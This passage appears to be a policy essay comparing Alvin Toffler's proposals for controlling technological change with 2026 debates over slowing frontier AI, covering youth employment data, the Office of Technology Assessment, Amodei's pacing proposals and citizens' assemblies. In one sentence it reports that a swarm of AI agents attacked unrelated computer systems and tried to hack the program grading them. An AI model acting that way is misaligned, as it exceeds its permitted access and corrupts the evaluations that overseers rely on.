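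Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works better for jobs than for weapons. AI won't change total employment much until employers across the economy adopt it, but a single user is enough to do harm with a new biological weapon, one of the dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI safely under control without scientific breakthroughs, but they say a reader can accept their economic argument without this one. Both pairs of writers could therefore be right if AI changes most workplaces slowly but a few dangerous uses arrive too fast for governments to respond.

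### Toffler on jobs and skills

Toffler's discussion of work in *Future Shock* is mostly about turnover. He expected technology to create and destroy occupations so quickly that people would have "serial careers" instead of one. He noted that the profession of airline flight engineer had emerged and begun to disappear within fifteen years. In a *Fortune* survey of 1,003 young executives, one in three held a job that had not existed before. Toffler thought organizations would become temporary too. Lockheed had set up an 11,000-person organization to build 58 military transport planes, with a planned life of five years. He called this way of working "ad-hocracy" and expected it to replace bureaucracy.

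Toffler thought every change of job caused stress, but he generally assumed there would be another job to go to. When a Philco executive told him that men now felt there was "another job right down the pike", Toffler added that for most of them there was. He made an exception for the poor, who were the last to be hired and the first to be fired.

Job turnover did not keep rising at the rate Toffler saw. He reported that Americans had held their current jobs for an average of 4.2 years, down from 4.6 three years earlier. In January 2024, more than half a century later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median at 3.9 years.

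Toffler's remedy was education that prepared people to keep learning. A popular saying attributed to him, that the illiterate of the twenty-first century will be those who cannot "learn, unlearn and relearn", combines two passages of *Future Shock*. Toffler wrote that schools should teach students "how to learn, unlearn and relearn". He then quoted the psychologist Herbert Gerjuoy on illiteracy: "Tomorrow's illiterate will not be the man who can't read" but the one who has not learned how to learn.

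Unemployment gets more attention in *The Third Wave*, where Toffler expected word processors and speech recognition to eliminate much of a secretary's work. He thought some office workers would rise to more responsible positions while others would move down "and eventually out". But he did not forecast mass technological unemployment. He recalled that economists and trade unionists had predicted it in the 1950s and early 1960s, and employment had grown instead. Between 1963 and 1973, Japan had the highest investment in new technology of seven countries and the fastest growth in jobs, while Britain invested least in machinery and lost the most jobs. Asked where tomorrow's jobs would come from, he answered "Nobody knows". He expected pressure on the job market to grow, perhaps dramatically, but thought it naive to single out the computer as the cause.

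Toffler imagined people combining part-time paid work with making things for themselves, and he asked whether those who raise children at home should receive an income. Mother Jones' *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?* is therefore too harsh when it complains that the Tofflers never mention what "the masses" should do once they become redundant. But Toffler was suggesting a new way of life, and he did not work out how a laid-off typist would pay the rent in the meantime.

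*Future Shock* stressed the harm caused by change. In the introduction to *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler said the new book gave equal importance to the harm caused by not changing some things quickly enough.

### When jobs disappear faster than workers can move

Speed can matter even when the total number of lost jobs stays the same. Suppose 100 jobs vanish and 10 of the displaced workers can find new ones each year. If the losses are spread over 20 years, five people lose their jobs each year and all of them find new ones promptly. If the losses happen over two years, 20 people have found work by the end and 80 are still looking. It takes eight more years for all of them to find jobs. On average, each of the 100 workers loses about four years of employment.

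By the same arithmetic, delay helps only up to a point. Spreading the job losses over ten years would be enough to avoid a backlog of people looking for work, so spreading them over twenty would postpone the technology's benefits without saving anyone from unemployment. The right pace depends on how fast people can move to new jobs, which retraining or a strong economy could change.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo formalized this kind of reasoning in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022). In their model, workers cannot move instantly out of jobs that machines or imports have taken over, so a sudden shock lowers their incomes more in the short run than a gradual one. A government can spread the shock out with a temporary tax on the new technology. A small tax costs society little, because the machines it keeps out are barely cheaper than the workers they would have replaced. The benefit to workers who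 have not yet moved can be larger than this cost. As these workers find other jobs, the benefit shrinks and the government phases out the tax.

Lehr and Restrepo derive formulas for the best tax path and apply them to the automation of routine jobs and to competition from Chinese imports, finding that a temporary tax would have been worthwhile in both cases. The argument is weaker where a government can compensate the losers directly, since it could then let the technology spread at full speed. They did not study generative AI, and their result applies to it only if AI displaces workers faster than they can move to other jobs.

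### Who has lost work so far

The clearest sign of such displacement is among the youngest workers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first reported it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the American payroll company ADP. They compared age groups across occupations with more and less exposure to AI, adjusting for company-wide events such as a drop in sales. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put the youngest group's employment 19 percent below that of their peers.

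The Banque de France found something similar in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. By contrast, according to the news site Head Topics, Statistics Canada's 2026 study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a common cause, such as a weaker economy, for at least part of the Canadian decline.

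The French result suggests that companies are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff. If so, the backlog consists of graduates who never got a first job, and they will not appear in layoff statistics. In the American data, experienced workers have done better than beginners, the opposite of one worry in *Future Shock*. Toffler quoted Harold Leavitt, a professor of industrial administration, who thought experience was rapidly losing its advantage over new knowledge, so that managers might have to plan careers that moved downward with age.

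A 19 percent shortfall less than four years after ChatGPT appeared is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects take decades, at least for this group. It is also far from a labor market overwhelmed by AI. Radiology shows how wrong a forecast based on capability alone can be. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

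### The feeling that AI is moving too fast

Public unease about the pace of AI is much more widespread than measured harm. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted it to develop as quickly as possible. Because the question asked people to choose between safety and speed, the answers give little evidence of whether the current pace distresses them.

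Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the sense of unprecedented speed as a bias, but later changed their minds. In the 1990s people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and learned gradually as prices fell. New AI capabilities, by contrast, reach everyone at once. People constantly have to decide whether to use them, and hear that they will fall behind if they don't. Toffler described overload in a similar way.

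But having to make more decisions does not by itself harm people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people usually decide not to use a new capability. To show that the pace itself does harm, researchers would have to follow workers for several years, some in workplaces that adopted AI quickly and others in workplaces that adopted it slowly, and compare their health, income and employment.

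## Who should control the pace, and by what means

In the last two chapters of *Future Shock*, Toffler proposed a program for public control of technology, without waiting for proof that the pace of change was doing harm. Parts of the program closely resemble the proposals for slowing AI that companies and governments argued over in 2026.

### Toffler's "machinery for screening machines"

Toffler wanted societies to ask four questions about every major technology before it spread. The first three concerned its physical side effects, including those that appear far away or years later, as with DDT; its long-term effects on social and psychological life; and its effects on what people value. The fourth, which he thought almost nobody had investigated, was whether the technology would help people control "the rate and direction of subsequent advance" or would accelerate processes that nobody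 controlled.

Toffler proposed several checks on new technology. A public agency, the technology ombudsman, would investigate complaints about irresponsible uses of technology and could sue for damages. Companies would set up "consequence analysis staffs", and the law might require them to test an innovation in a pilot area and publish a report on its effects before releasing it widely. They might also pay premiums into an insurance pool. For the most disruptive innovations, an appraisal agency could seek an injunction to delay release until the public had studied and discussed them. Toffler preferred self-policing by industry where it worked, but he thought it often failed.

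He insisted these controls need not limit the freedom to do research. He wrote that the issue was "not discovery but diffusion, not invention but application".

The fourth question is hard to apply. In Toffler's theory, nearly every successful technology gives people ideas for others, so an agency that took the question literally could object to almost any useful technology. He suggested weighing the "accelerative pressures" against the benefits but gave no way to measure them.

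Toffler also did not trust experts to choose a society's goals. He proposed "social future assemblies", in which citizens would serve for a few days or weeks, as jurors do, and decide what they wanted their city or country to become, with help from technical staff. The results would be advisory. To show what was possible, he described a televised game held in the spring of 1969, in which 50,000 high school students followed an imaginary war in the Congo and telephoned advice to the teams playing the governments.

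Toffler called this mixture of citizen participation and systematic thinking about the future "anticipatory democracy". He defended it mainly on practical grounds, arguing that small groups in a fast-moving, interdependent society gain the power to disrupt everyone else, which makes goals imposed from above harder to carry out. Planners who never hear from the people affected also learn too late that a plan has gone wrong. He conceded that he knew no sure way to represent everyone equally.

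### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress was already working on one of these institutions. Toffler cited a proposal by Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, for a federal Technology Assessment Board. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that Daddario announced the idea in 1966, so Toffler endorsed the proposal but did not inspire it. The proposal became law in 1972, creating the congressional Office of Technology Assessment.

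As the plan moved through Congress, the office lost most of its resemblance to Toffler's screen, and it ended up with no power to delay any technology. Larry Ruff, an economist, told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to determine a technology's effects on them, even in the past. He recommended charging polluters a fee instead. Other critics called the plan "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that nobody intended to regulate "every gadget that comes down", and he and his colleagues began to stress instead that Congress needed its own technical advice because it depended on the executive branch for expertise. Kunkle concludes that Congress kept tight control and got an agency that answered its requests for information, not an independent early-warning system.

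The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies in more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative. Some critics complained that the office, which was meant to help Congress keep up with technology, took too long to complete its studies for the pace of lawmaking.

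The new Republican majority in Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when Newt Gingrich, an admirer of Toffler, was Speaker of the House. Gingrich became Speaker that January and told the Ways and Means Committee to judge each proposal by whether it would help move America into the "Third Wave information society". The Los Angeles Times' *What Gingrich Skipped in His Guru's Bible* (1995) reports that *The Third Wave* topped his reading list for conservative legislators. When it lost its funding, the office had a budget of $22 million and about 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It closed on September 29.

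The office's critics said it duplicated the work of other agencies. Daniel Greenberg, writing in *The Scientist*, blamed its closure on "political pique" and penny-pinching. Either way, Gingrich had adopted Toffler's account of the information economy but not his proposals for screening technology. Congress never repealed the 1972 law. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left out the money, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, opened its own technology assessment office.

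### From anticipatory democracy to anticipatory governance

Some American states tried something like Toffler's assemblies. Hawaii held a Governor's Conference on the Year 2000 in August 1970, though its organizers had begun planning before *Future Shock* appeared. In 1974 Washington State started Alternatives for Washington, in which thousands of residents used meetings and questionnaires to choose among possible futures for the state. Clement Bezold, a political scientist, collected such experiments in *Anticipatory Democracy* (1978), for which Toffler wrote the introduction. The two men had founded the Institute for Alternative Futures with the futurist James Dator a year earlier, so here Toffler's influence is direct. Like the assemblies Toffler proposed, these exercises were only advisory, so the next governor or legislature could ignore them.

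The later field of anticipatory governance has a similar name but a looser connection to Toffler. In a 2014 article, David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, traced the term's history and defined the approach as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It relies on foresight, public engagement, and what he calls integration, in which social scientists work alongside researchers in laboratories. Toffler also called for foresight and public engagement, but the approach took shape in the 2000s around American nanotechnology policy, so he was at most a distant influence. Integration also starts earlier than his screen would have, since it tries to influence researchers before they have a product to release.

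Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger have applied this kind of foresight to AI. They asked 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators to write short scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news, and then to suggest remedies. Such a study can widen the range of dangers regulators consider, but it does not slow AI development.

### The proposals of 2026

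In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared legislators to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. Toffler had quoted Vickers making a similar point.

A month later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signers asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are among the people with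 the most influence over the pace.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress in capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He defines pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that this has happened, not as halting training.

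Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under the speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could have the power to block training or release. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states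 might then build powerful AI first.

Most of this has a counterpart in Toffler. The risk assessments would serve the same purpose as his consequence analysis staffs, and the power to block a model resembles his injunctions. Embedded evaluators fall somewhere between the self-policing he preferred and the public control he thought necessary when that failed. The speed limit addresses his fourth question, because an AI system that can do AI research is a very clear example of a technology that accelerates further change.

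### Why the controls now reach into research

Toffler would have checked a technology before it spread, but the pacing proposals would act earlier, while companies are still developing it. One reason is the short loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves AI before reaching customers. Slowing diffusion would have slowed Toffler's longer loop, but a check at release would come too late to affect the short one. Amodei would therefore make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

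A company could defend the waiting period in Toffler's terms, since it could still train the new model and would only have to delay one application of it, its use in research. But Toffler could separate free discovery from controlled application because, in his account, people made the discoveries. Once a machine helps make them, a rule about how a company may apply the machine is also a rule about research.

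Competition is the other reason. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Anthropic's conduct supports this. Although it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, its own waiting period is only 14 days, compared with the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

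In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the promise hopelessly weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is only to slow to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop.

A rough calculation supports part of his complaint. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would come between the takeoff of self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is in the range that Amodei said would make a large difference. Even the longer total overstates the delay, because a company can continue research with its older models during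 each wait.

### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

If companies and governments feel pressure to race, someone else may have to set the rules. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang describe two races, one inside the other. American companies resist binding rules by pointing to China, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. They argue that both races resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days, but a hunter who loses trust in the others leaves to catch a hare, even though everyone would prefer the stag.

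Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding back is worth 4 to a company if its rival also holds back and nothing if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. If the company believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 only when p exceeds 75 percent. Anything that makes the rival's restraint easier to see could therefore lead the company to hold back without being forced.

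Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could verify it, but they work by arrangement with the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. A rival government therefore has little reason to rely on them, so the assembly is meant to serve as the witness.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth more than 4, because the winner gained a lasting military or commercial lead, each side would do best to race even if it fully trusted the other. Assurance would then be insufficient, and only enforcement would work. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead is worth less than shared safety because it might ruin everyone, including the leader, but a government that thinks the danger is small will not accept that premise.

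Toffler also wanted citizens, not officials or engineers, to decide where technology should lead. His assemblies would have told elected representatives what people in one city or country wanted, whereas Landemore and Tang's assembly would have to persuade rival powers to trust each other, which would be hard without an army or a budget. Amodei says that slower progress would leave time for public deliberation, but his five principles don't include citizen participation.

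Both kinds of assembly are slow. Toffler imagined each nation spending five years examining its goals. France's citizens' convention on climate, a modern assembly chosen by lot, took about nine months. Neither could judge a new model within 90 days, so an assembly would have to set general conditions in advance and leave evaluators to apply them.

### The case against a speed limit

Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a short essay he called that criterion too vague to be practical. He warned that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, and pointed to the benefits at stake in medicine, education and renewable energy. He accepted that safety was critical but wanted more targeted measures.

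The later proposals partly meet these objections. They focus on the use of AI to improve AI, and they call for laws and international agreements because their supporters share Kurzweil's worry about falling behind. The criterion is still vague, since somebody must decide which models "advance the frontier". Kurzweil's point about benefits is the hardest to answer. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, more people will die with each month of delay. Like Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax on automation, a delay is justified only while people are using the time to prepare.

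Ruff's testimony of half a century ago contains a deeper objection to Toffler's program. If nobody can work out what a technology will do to society, a panel asked to clear it in advance can only guess. It is likely to err toward caution, because people who fear an innovation can already describe what they would lose, while many who would gain from it don't yet know that they would. Toffler's assemblies could only advise, but his appraisal agency could have delayed a technology for years because of a mistaken guess. Amodei's waiting period requires less foresight because evaluators would examine a model that already exists, and the wait would end on a fixed date. The objection applies more strongly to his proposal to let the government block training, which requires judging a system that nobody has built.

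David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects that Amodei's plan would benefit large companies. After the November essay he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that these companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, so they burden small companies more. A $10 million bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but it would use up the entire revenue of a company that takes in $10 million. Sacks added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

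Lawmakers could answer him by confining the rules to the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting smaller models to protect startups would leave that risk in place.

Sacks would instead let the companies slow down voluntarily and have courts make them pay for harm. In September he told them that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to rely on product liability instead of an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union is about to strengthen product liability. From December 9, 2026,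 people harmed by standalone software will be able to claim under strict liability, without having to prove negligence.

Companies that followed Sacks's advice to "agree" might need the exemption he refuses, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Without one, each would have to slow down alone. Liability also has limits, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover, and Amodei fears damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Toffler also wanted his ombudsman to bring damage suits, but he thought assigning responsibility after the fact was "hardly sufficient".

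Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. So far, the industry has largely done so. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, and Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI by early December.
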